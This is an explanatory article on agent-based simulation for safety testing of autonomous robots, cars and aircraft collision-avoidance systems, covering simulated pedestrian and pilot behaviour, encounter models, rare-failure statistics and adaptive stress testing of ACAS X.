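# Agent-based simulation for testing autonomous robots: random, irrational and hostile actors as a source of rare dangerous situations

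## What simulated actors are for, and why rare dangers are hard to test

Autonomous robots choose their own movements. They include delivery robots, driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and the robot arms that work beside people in factories. They share their space with people, animals and other machines whose behaviour varies and is sometimes foolish. Agent-based simulation is one way to test how the robots cope. Engineers build a virtual street, workshop or airspace, fill it with simulated people and vehicles that each follow their own rules, and run the robot's control software among them. They then look for dangerous situations, especially those that might take years to occur in a real trial.

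A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement when a child runs across in front of it from left to right. The robot slows, predicts that she will keep going, and steers left to pass behind her. But she has dropped a glove, and she turns and runs back for it, into the gap the robot is entering. There would have been no danger if the child had kept running or the robot had stood still.

Collisions of roughly this sort do happen. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), an article on liability for injuries caused by robots, describes how a food-delivery robot knocked over a child not yet four who was running about a restaurant in Chaozhou, China, in March 2024. The restaurant told the court that its staff had asked the mother several times to mind the child, so the behaviour came as no surprise. The court still made the restaurant bear half the loss.

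A street case followed in January 2026 in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), a nine-year-old got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. A driverless Waymo taxi was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Five days later the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), its officials asked whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" so near a school at drop-off time, a standard that is hard to write down as a requirement.

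### Why requirements and test drives miss such situations

Suppose the developer of the delivery robot requires it to stop for any person within two metres ahead, and tests this with a dummy that crosses at constant speed. The robot passes the test, but the dummy never turns back. Turning back matters only once the robot has committed to a path behind the dummy.

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) uses two invented courier robots to illustrate how testing can miss dangerous situations. One meets an ice-cream van with a large object on its roof, which the robot's software takes for something like a tank gun, and flees through a garden fence. The other leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, assuming it can drive on the grass as usual, but the grass is covered in snow and the robot slides towards a group of children with a sledge. The usual criteria for deciding when to stop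 testing would not necessarily have exposed either fault. Engineers can execute every line of the code and still miss a situation for which no code exists, or check every requirement and miss terrain that the requirements don't mention. A set of representative scenarios tends to be small and to follow a fixed course, whereas much of the trouble starts when the robot has left that course and has to improvise. Testers may also share the programmers' mistaken assumptions and so fail to test for the faults those assumptions cause.

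A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved such a gap in the requirements. An Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software predicted an object's path partly from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continued to classify that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and dropped her tracking history at each change. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did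 not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". There were other failings, including a distracted safety operator, but testing the software against its list of requirements would not have revealed this one, because the list did not cover jaywalking.

Ordinary driving reveals some of these interactions, though sometimes through a collision. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, November 2026) describes a collision that happened after a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo changed its software afterwards.

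### The parts of a simulation

The *system under test* is the robot, vehicle or control software whose safety is in question. An *actor* is any simulated person, animal, vehicle or robot that this system has to deal with. An *agent-based model* is a simulation in which each actor follows its own rules and the situation arises from their interaction, so nobody has to script it.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole system that is not written into any single actor's rules. An accident in Tallinn in October 2026 is an example. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported that a delivery robot had entered traffic and collided with a bus. According to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in the online incident register The Machine Record, the robot went out against a red light, the bus driver braked sharply,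 and standing passengers fell. A simulation that included the robot and the bus but no standing passengers would have recorded only a minor collision.

A single simulation run needs an initial state, rules for the actors, a random seed and a monitor. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) use a simple version in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. The initial state is a car at one end of a straight road 99 metres long, with pedestrians at random places on the pavements. The rules determine what each pedestrian may do at every step of simulated time. The simplest kind of pedestrian chooses at random whether to stand still or move forward, backward, left or right. The seed is a number from which the computer generates its random choices. Reusing a seed reproduces the starting positions, so the researchers can compare different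 kinds of pedestrian fairly and an engineer can replay a run that went wrong.

The monitor is code that checks a stated condition during the run, or afterwards from the log. Here the condition was that a pedestrian had entered the car's path between 12 and 21 metres ahead. The car travelled at 9 metres per second and needed 12 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian had stepped out any closer, a collision would have been unavoidable and the test uninformative. Each run ended when the condition was met or the car reached the end of the road, with 1,000 runs for each kind of pedestrian. The car did not brake or steer, because the researchers only wanted to measure how often the pedestrians produced a useful test. In a full test, the monitor would also record whether the car avoided the collision.

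### Four kinds of actor

The rules that a tester gives the actors determine which dangers can appear. A *stochastic* actor picks its actions at random from a stated probability distribution, like a pedestrian who chooses one of five moves at each step. A *boundedly rational* actor pursues a sensible aim with limited information, time or ability to calculate, usually by rule of thumb. An example is a simulated bus driver who brakes hard for anything in the lane because there is no time to consider the standing passengers.

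An *irrational* actor acts against its own interest, against an instruction or on a misjudgement. An example is a simulated pedestrian who reads a sign forbidding people to cross, then crosses anyway in front of a fast car. Whether an actor is irrational depends on what it knows. Signs in Tempe forbade crossing where the woman crossed, but the two nearest her path faced the roadway, away from the median where she started. A modeller could just as well represent her as acting sensibly on what she could see.

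An *adversarial* actor is one whose behaviour the tester has optimised to make the system under test fail. Over thousands of runs, a search program would vary when the simulated child turns round and keep the timings that bring the delivery robot closest to her. The behaviour need not be malicious, since a real child could turn round at the same moment by accident.

Randomness and irrationality are different, though people easily confuse them. Randomness describes how the model generates a choice, while irrationality describes whether the choice is bad for the actor. A pedestrian who waits for the green light and then sets off after a random delay is still acting rationally. Someone who always crosses at the same forbidden spot and at the same pace is irrational but predictable.

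A simulation of random pedestrians can miss common behaviour. The road that Chance and colleagues simulated is 12 metres wide, or eight forward steps of 1.5 metres. If all five possible moves are equally likely at each step, a pedestrian takes eight forward steps in a row about once in 390,000 attempts (5 to the power of 8). People often stride across city roads without looking, but this behaviour would hardly ever appear in that simulation.

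### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the p at which this probability is 5%, because a system with a higher failure rate would have been more than 95% likely to fail at least once. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

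Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a true death rate of 3%, because at that rate a surgeon would still see no deaths in a hundred operations about one time in twenty.

The same reasoning produces an often-quoted figure about driverless cars. The death rate on US roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without causing a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. If each mile counts as one test, 3/n must equal 1.09/100,000,000, so n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles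 per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death on the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, by their formula for tests with a known number of failures.

Fleets have grown since then. NHTSA put the number of Waymo cars with the system involved in Santa Monica at 3,067. On the same round-the-clock schedule, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But those cars are already on public streets, and Kalra and Paddock were concerned with evidence a developer could have before release. More frequent harms require fewer test miles. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

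Showing that a rate is below some ceiling also takes far fewer miles than measuring it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Their hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far, and even the 3,067 cars would need thirteen.

One objection is that this way of counting ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, a contributor who had reworked the problem with colleagues points out that developers always take many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they could justify beforehand. The correction seems fair, but it does little to strengthen the case for test driving, because the same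 contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

Simulation shortens testing because computers can work through miles far faster than cars can drive them. The rule still applies, but it bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world, where the modeller decides how often children turn back.

### Finding, estimating and arguing

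Finding a failure, estimating how often it occurs and arguing that a system is safe are three different tasks, and a simulation that does one of them well may be useless for another.

One run is enough to find a failure. If a search shows that the delivery robot hits the child when she turns back 0.8 seconds after passing it, the engineers can replay the collision, understand it and fix the fault. Adversarial actors suit this work because it doesn't depend on how likely the event is. For the same reason, 900 collisions in 1,000 adversarial runs can't be used to estimate how many to expect on a real pavement.

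Estimating how often a dangerous situation occurs requires a *behaviour distribution*, which is the set of probabilities a model gives to the things actors may do. For example, it specifies how many children run past a robot, how many of them turn back, and how soon. If these probabilities are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, no matter how many simulations are run. When dangerous behaviour may be so rare that nearly every run is uneventful, testers often use importance sampling, which means simulating the behaviour more often than it occurs and reweighting the results to correct for this.

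A safety argument has to cover situations that nobody tested. Alexander and colleagues observe that any choice of tests rests on a "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that the system will behave alike, or at least fail alike, in all the situations the testers treat as equivalent. A run in which the child turns back after 0.8 seconds can represent one at 0.9 seconds only if there is reason to think that the robot's software does nothing different between those two times.

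Alexander and colleagues also argue that testing alone cannot support a claim that software has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing even that rate takes 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. The death rate on US roads is about one per 3.7 million hours of driving, assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour. They hold that tests can contribute to claims several orders of magnitude stronger than one failure in 10,000 hours if other evidence supports those claims too. A safety case is the structured argument that brings such evidence together for a stated use of the system.

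## Simulated pilots drawn from radar records

Aviation authorities have relied on simulated actors since the 1980s, when they needed to know whether the new Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) would prevent mid-air collisions or cause new ones. All large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry TCAS. It tracks nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders, radio devices that reply with a code and an altitude. If another aircraft seems about to come too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed.

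Flight tests can cover only a few such situations, and near-collisions are too rare for recordings to supply the rest. Engineers therefore fit a statistical model, called an *encounter model*, to recorded flights and draw millions of random encounters from it. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, trace the method to a model that the American research organisation MITRE built in 1984 with data from 12 radar sites. Its simulated aircraft could manoeuvre only vertically, yet it supported the US decision to make TCAS compulsory on larger transport aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later added horizontal movement. Even then, an aircraft could make only one manoeuvre in each dimension, so once it began to descend it could not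 return to climbing.

### From radar tracks to random encounters

In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and two government departments asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory for new models of encounters between aircraft. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues describe one of these models in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008). It covers encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. They call these encounters correlated because a controller may already have warned a pilot, which would make the movements of the two aircraft related.

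The encounters came from nine months of data from more than 120 radars. A coarse filter picked out about 5.2 million pairs of aircraft that came near each other, and stricter filters reduced these to 411,867 encounters. The discarded pairs included 125,003 flying in formation and 10,940 landing on parallel runways, since those aircraft were close together on purpose.

The researchers then reduced each encounter to sixteen variables. Most are fixed for the whole encounter, such as the altitude layer, the class of airspace, the angle between the two paths, and the horizontal and vertical distances at the closest point. Only the turn rate and vertical speed of each aircraft change from second to second. A radar sweeps past an aircraft every 5 to 12 seconds, so the researchers smoothed the tracks and interpolated between sweeps. They sorted the values into bins (one bin holds vertical speeds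 from 400 to 1,000 feet per minute) and counted how often each combination occurred.

These counts fill the tables of a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the lowest altitude layer, for example, 22,504 of 197,960 encounters took place in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The researchers add one to the count for each of the four airspace categories, so the model's probability of Class B is 22,505/197,964, or 11.4%. Adding one barely changes this probability, but elsewhere it prevents combinations that did not occur in those nine months from having a probability of zero.

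A second network, a *dynamic* Bayesian network, gives the probabilities of the next second's turn rates and vertical speeds, given the present ones. A complete transition table would need hundreds of millions of entries, far more than the data could fill. The network needs only thousands because it leaves out dependencies that the data do not support.

To create an encounter, a program follows the arrows, drawing an altitude layer, then a class of airspace given that layer, and so on until it has a complete geometry for the point of closest approach. It draws about 50 seconds of manoeuvres, flies the two aircraft separately, and then shifts and rotates their tracks so that they reach the chosen geometry 40 seconds after the start. The simulated pilots have no destination and cannot see the other aircraft. Their manoeuvres are purely random, with turns about as frequent as those of recorded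 aircraft in similar conditions.

Kochenderfer and colleagues checked the model against features they had not built into it. The aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft were already close 40 seconds beforehand made up 0.34% of the recordings and 0.56% of the generated set. The researchers considered these results realistic. The model produces about two thirds too many of these slow encounters, but TCAS performs less well in them, so the error probably makes the test slightly harder.

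### Near-collisions and the risk ratio

Collisions are too rare to count conveniently even in simulation, so engineers count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. They run the same encounters with and without the collision-avoidance system. The *risk ratio* is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

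Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near mid-air collisions without the collision avoidance system and 300 with it. The risk ratio is 300/2,000, or 0.15, so the system reduces the risk by 85%. But the system may have caused some of the remaining 300. Perhaps it failed to resolve 260 dangerous encounters and turned 40 harmless ones into near-collisions by sending a pilot into the other aircraft's path. Engineers can find such cases only if they keep harmless encounters in the set.

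A risk ratio doesn't measure how often near-collisions happen. To calculate that, engineers multiply the probability of a near-collision per encounter by the number of encounters per flight hour. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of encounters at about 0.02 per flight hour for aircraft flying under a code assigned by a controller. In the invented example, the rate would fall from one near-collision in 25,000 flight hours to one in about 167,000.

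If the estimate of 0.02 is wrong, both rates are wrong by the same factor, so the risk ratio doesn't change. A mistake about how pilots respond to advisories doesn't cancel, because pilots receive advisories only in the runs with the system.

### Pilots who ignore the advisory

In ICAO's standard pilot model, the pilot always complies with advisories. The pilot responds to the first advisory after 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g, and to any later advisory after 2.5 seconds and a little more sharply. TCAS chooses and times its first advisories on the assumption that pilots respond this way.

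Many pilots don't comply with collision avoidance advisories. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) examined 80,955 recorded encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate is 1,500. Even by this generous measure, only 56% complied. Compliance was 77% for advisories to descend, 44% for advisories to climb, and 29% when the advisory opposed the aircraft's current vertical movement.

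Ignoring an advisory can be rational. US crews may decline one if they can clearly see the other aircraft or believe that complying would be dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated in altitude, and another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. A pilot about to land who can see the neighbouring aircraft lined up with its own runway has good reason to continue the landing.

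Londner and Moss fitted a Bayesian network to these recordings to find out which circumstances affect compliance. Five did so directly:

- whether the advisory opposes the current vertical movement
- whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory is to climb or descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the current vertical speed

The resulting table gives a probability of compliance for each combination. For aircraft less than a nautical mile apart on parallel approaches and descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, the probability is 4.4% if the advisory is to climb and 99.98% if it is to descend. The second figure is weak evidence of obedience, since an aircraft already descending that fast meets the criterion without the pilot doing anything.

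They then ran nearly four million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, using importance sampling to include many dangerous ones. They compared a simulation in which 66% of pilots complied, whatever the encounter, with one that took each probability of compliance from the table. Average compliance was 66% in both, but the risk ratio was 21% higher with the table when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one had it. In the invented example above, a 21% increase would raise the ratio from 0.15 to about 0.18 and the number of near-collisions from 300 to 363.

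The difference arises because the simulated pilots tended to comply least where complying would have helped most. For example, say two kinds of encounter are equally common, and complying lowers the probability of a near-collision by 0.4 in the first but makes no difference in the second. If pilots comply 66% of the time in both, the average reduction is 0.66 × 0.4 ÷ 2, or 0.132. If they comply 50% of the time in the first and 82% in the second, average compliance is still 66% but the average reduction is only 0.1.

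Londner and Moss acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The simulated encounters in which complying helped most were typically head-on and level. The recordings behind their compliance probabilities were more varied, and many came from aircraft on parallel paths whose pilots could probably see each other. Pilots who really were on a collision course might comply more often than the table implies. The figure of 21% may therefore be wrong, but there is still a case for letting compliance vary with the situation.

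Their model also covers only whether pilots comply, and those who comply react with the standard delay and acceleration. A pilot who climbs when instructed to descend counts as not responding, so the simulated aircraft continues on its original path, though in reality a wrong manoeuvre could be more dangerous than no manoeuvre.

### Late and uneven responses

*Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) describes CAVEAT, an agent-based model that includes pilots' delays and uneven manoeuvres. It was built by a team from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, Eurocontrol and a Spanish company. Each simulated aircraft has its own sensors, flight controls, pilot and collision-avoidance software. The pilot's reaction time is drawn from a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow reactions, and the vertical speed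 and acceleration also vary. The probability that the pilot responds to an advisory at all can depend on the altitude, whether the aircraft is on a parallel approach, and how the pilot responded to earlier advisories.

The team ran industry versions of TCAS II and ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa belongs to the newer ACAS X family, which engineers have also searched for failures using adaptive stress testing. In one example, two aircraft fly level at the same altitude on crossing paths and will collide unless somebody acts. The researchers ran this example once without variation, then 10,000 times for each added source of variation.

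| What varies | TCAS II: mean vertical miss | TCAS II: near mid-air collisions | ACAS Xa: mean vertical miss | ACAS Xa: near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 ft | 0 | 1,200 ft | 0 |
| Sensor errors | 783 ft | 0 | 1,061 ft | 0 |
| Sensor errors; pilots' delay, vertical speed and acceleration | 867 ft | 0 | 1,146 ft | 0 |
| All of these, and pilots ignore each advisory with 20% probability | 963 ft | 0.58% | 1,054 ft | 1.14% |

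Sensor errors alone made the advisories unpredictable. In the single run without sensor errors, TCAS II sent the first aircraft down and the second up. With sensor errors, it was about equally likely to send each aircraft either way. None of these 10,000 runs produced a near-collision, which by the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the probability of one at about 0.03%. Near-collisions appeared only when pilots could ignore advisories. In those runs the average miss distance with TCAS II rose, so an engineer who looked only at averages would have thought the situation safer.

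In this example, ACAS Xa had about twice as many near-collisions as TCAS II, even though it usually kept the aircraft further apart. One encounter is too little evidence that ACAS Xa is the worse system, and Stroeve and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. In their second example, the aircraft would have passed about 3,000 feet apart horizontally in any case, and no near-collisions occurred. An earlier validation study using many encounter sets found near-collisions less likely with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II, but Stroeve and colleagues point out that it gave little information about the pilot and sensor models behind its results.

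They also argue that validators should not simply copy the probability models that a system's designers used. This matters for ACAS X because its designers optimise its decisions against models of sensor errors and pilot responses. If validators reuse a mistaken pilot model, the test will contain the same mistake as the design and won't reveal it.

CAVEAT's pilots are still better than real ones in some respects. They understand every advisory instantly and correctly, and when they respond, they aim for the vertical speed it specifies. The model has no pilot who misreads "descend" as "climb", and no sensor that fails completely.

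### What the radar records leave out

An encounter model can reproduce only the kinds of flying that its radars recorded and its filters kept. The recordings for the Lincoln Laboratory model contain few unmanned aircraft, if any. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected the model to suit drones that file flight plans and obey controllers as other aircraft do. They warned that it would need adjusting for drones that behave differently, and that drones probably turn and climb at different rates from other aircraft.

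Aircraft without transponders are also hard to model, because their radar echoes give a horizontal position but no altitude. The laboratory used small aircraft flying by sight as stand-ins for them in a separate model of encounters that involve no controller. Kochenderfer and colleagues considered the small aircraft a good substitute for much of this traffic, but not for most balloons, gliders and ultralights, which fly quite differently.

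Violent manoeuvres are missing as well. To remove radar errors, the researchers deleted points that implied a climb or descent faster than 5,000 feet per minute or a turn faster than 10 degrees per second. This filter would also have deleted a startled pilot's real dive at 6,000 feet per minute. The generator never exceeds 5,000 feet per minute or 8 degrees per second. Adding one to every count doesn't help, because it only makes unseen combinations of values possible within those limits.

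The model is meant to show what aircraft do before any collision-avoidance system intervenes, but some of the recorded manoeuvres were probably responses to TCAS. The researchers couldn't tell which, but they expected little bias because compliance with TCAS in the US was low. The model is also limited to encounters between exactly two aircraft.

### Airports and drones

The original model covers aircraft that meet away from airports or only pass through the airspace around them. It has no runways, so its aircraft don't line up to land. Weinert, Underhill and colleagues (2022) modelled some of the missing encounters in *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area*, which describes each aircraft's position relative to a runway. One aircraft must be taking off or landing in a straight line, while the other may be landing, taking off or passing through. They trained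 one version on FAA radar data and another on signals collected by volunteers' receivers, partly to see how much each source's biases affected the result. The volunteers' data covered Martha's Vineyard, for example, where the radar data had no coverage.

The researchers built this model for *detect-and-avoid* systems, which electronically detect other aircraft and keep clear of them, as a pilot on board would do by looking out. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, had asked for the model in connection with its detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023), in a plan for further work on the models, reports that encounters from this and other models supported the safety analysis for revision B of that standard.

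Small drones needed a different definition of a near-collision, since two of them can pass 400 feet apart without much danger. Weinert and other researchers proposed a limit of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, which encloses a volume nearly 670 times smaller than the usual one. RTCA adopted it in DO-396, its standard for the small-drone version of ACAS X. Simulated encounters also helped determine which advisories a system for helicopters and air taxis should give. Researchers at Stanford University found that advisories to change speed reduced the risk of collision but were less safe and less efficient than advisories to turn, climb or descend, and RTCA's committee left the speed advisories out.

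The underlying mathematics did not change between 2008 and 2023. MIT Lincoln Laboratory said this was partly because the standards bodies wanted models they could understand and trust, though it also planned to support newer machine-learning methods. Its next priority was the airspace around the busiest airports, which the 2022 model had left out and where companies were planning many low-altitude drone flights.

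## Adaptive stress testing of an aircraft system and of industrial robot cells

Random encounters drawn from a statistical model can show how often a collision-avoidance system fails, but they are a slow way to find individual failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) cite results from nearly six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 5,700 with ACAS Xa. An engineer studying why the system fails would have to run thousands of uneventful encounters for each one that ended in a near collision.

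Lee and colleagues search for failures directly with *adaptive stress testing*, which looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually chooses the actions that earn the most reward more often. The program controls the pilots, pedestrians, wind or sensor errors that the system under test has to deal with, not the system itself.

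### The most probable path to failure

Simulated time advances in steps. At step t the simulator is in state s_t and a *disturbance* x_t occurs, which can be any random influence, such as a gust or a pilot's decision to turn. A model of the surroundings gives p(x_t | s_t), the probability of that disturbance in that state. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent of each other except through the state. The probability of a whole path is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the task is to

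maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), provided that the last state, s_T, is a failure.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the researchers had to turn this product into a sum. They chose these rewards:

- a bonus R_E if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to one
- log p(x_t | s_t) at every other step

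The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the path's probability. Because the logarithm always increases, the path with the largest sum also has the largest product. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the logarithm's convexity. The logarithm is in fact concave, but the argument needs only that it increases.)

Suppose a simulated child can collide with the delivery robot by two routes, each taking three steps. On the first route, the steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so the route has a probability of 0.01 and the natural logarithms of the step probabilities add up to −4.61. On the second, each step has a probability of 0.3, so the route has a probability of 0.027 and the logarithms add up to −3.61. The second collision is 2.7 times as probable and scores higher.

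The bonus has to be large. If the child keeps running, with a probability of 0.9 at each step, and passes two metres from the robot, the path scores −0.32 for its steps and −2 for the miss, a total of −2.32. Without a bonus, this harmless run would score higher than both collisions. With a bonus of 100, the collisions score 95.4 and 96.4, so the program favours any collision over a miss, and more probable collisions over less probable ones. It does not distinguish between mild and severe failures.

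*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies the same idea to a car approaching a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second. The program controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Each step carries a penalty based on how far the pedestrian's movement and the sensor errors differ from their averages, which replaces the log-probability. A pedestrian who drifts slightly off course while the sensors misjudge the distance therefore scores better than one who leaps at the car.

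Koren and colleagues argue that knowing the most likely failure also bounds the likelihood of failures, since no other failure can be more likely. This limits the probability of each single path, but not the total probability of failure. A thousand different paths with a probability of one in a million each would add up to one in a thousand. The bound also requires the program to have found the most likely failure path, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a local optimum.

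### Searching a simulator that hides its state

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as compiled software, and the researchers could neither read nor set its internal state. A search program normally needs to identify the current state so that it can return there and try something else.

Lee and colleagues solved this by making the program choose a random seed for each step. To return to a situation 20 steps into an encounter, the program restarts the encounter and replays the 20 seeds that led there.

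The program chooses the seeds by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also used in software that plays Go. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds tried so far, and each branch is a possible next seed. Every run starts at the root, and at each node the program either tries a new seed or repeats an old one. It may add a new seed only while the number already tried there is below kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits to the node. With the researchers' settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits. Without this limit, the program could keep trying new seeds and never repeat one often enough to judge it.

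When it repeats a seed, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q(s, x) is the average reward that earlier runs collected from that branch onwards, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the program has tried the branch. The second term favours branches that have been tried less often, and c sets the strength of this preference. When the program reaches a sequence that isn't yet in the tree, it adds a node, picks seeds at random until the run ends, and updates the averages along the path. Random seeds produce disturbances with the probabilities given by the model, so this last part of each run is ordinary random simulation.

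Adaptive stress testing treats the system under test as a black box, but the simulated environment must provide the probability of each disturbance, as Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. Testers therefore need a behaviour distribution for the actors before the search can begin.

### Near-collisions with ACAS X

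Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it, and reported the failures to its developers. In the first experiment, two aircraft carried the same prototype. The researchers took starting positions from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, choosing ones likely to lead to a near-collision. Sensors were free of errors, and pilots always complied with advisories after a short delay, much as in ICAO's standard pilot model. The search controlled everything else the pilots did, including their vertical manoeuvres before they responded and their turns throughout.

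The researchers searched 100 encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near-collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison, they gave tree search and ordinary random simulation equal computing time. Tree search found more near-collisions as that time increased, while random simulation found none.

Several near-collisions depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first pilot had received an advisory to climb but before that pilot had responded, so the first pilot's aircraft began its climb from below the other. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilots' delay left too little time, and the near-collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

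In other cases the pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, for example by descending when told to climb, and complied only after the response delay. During the delay, pilots kept flying as the encounter model dictated, so they went the wrong way because the search had picked random manoeuvres in that direction, not because they had decided to disobey. The search therefore exposed the danger of a wrong manoeuvre only for the few seconds of the delay. ACAS X seemed able to resolve most such cases. A near-collision usually required a very aggressive manoeuvre, which Lee and colleagues considered very rare in practice.

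They judged another group of failures to be even rarer than the model implied. In these, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes, and one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other as they were about to pass. Real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, a warning that comes before any advisory, and would be less likely to make this manoeuvre. The simulator left out the effect of these alerts. The developers could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then also issue more advisories in harmless encounters.

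The second experiment involved three aircraft, evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre. The researchers found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these revealed a fault in how the systems coordinate. Avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft will climb and which will descend, so three aircraft need three agreements. Usually one aircraft ends up above the other two, one below them, and the third receives conflicting messages and stays level between them. But if A is to pass above B, B above C and C above A, all three receive conflicting messages. In the simulated cases, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation.

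The ACAS X developers told the researchers that they already knew of this fault, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. The search therefore taught the developers nothing new about the cause, but the result is still good evidence for the method, because the search found a real design fault without any information about how the coordination worked.

### Why these are not accident rates

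18 in 100 is about a thousand times the probability of 1 in 5,700 quoted above. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different prototypes, but that can't explain so large a gap. The searched encounters started in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the program then had 2,000 attempts to find the worst plausible behaviour from each. An encounter counts towards the 18 even if only one attempt ended badly.

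The other 82 encounters don't count as tests that ACAS X passed, either. A near-collision may have been impossible from those starting positions, or the program may have failed to find one. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because it requires independent tests drawn from the conditions of interest, and these runs were neither independent nor drawn from those conditions.

The 25% figure for three aircraft is also not evidence that they are in more danger than two. The researchers made only half as many runs per encounter as before, and they drew speeds, altitudes and vertical rates evenly from fixed ranges without using radar records to determine which combinations were common.

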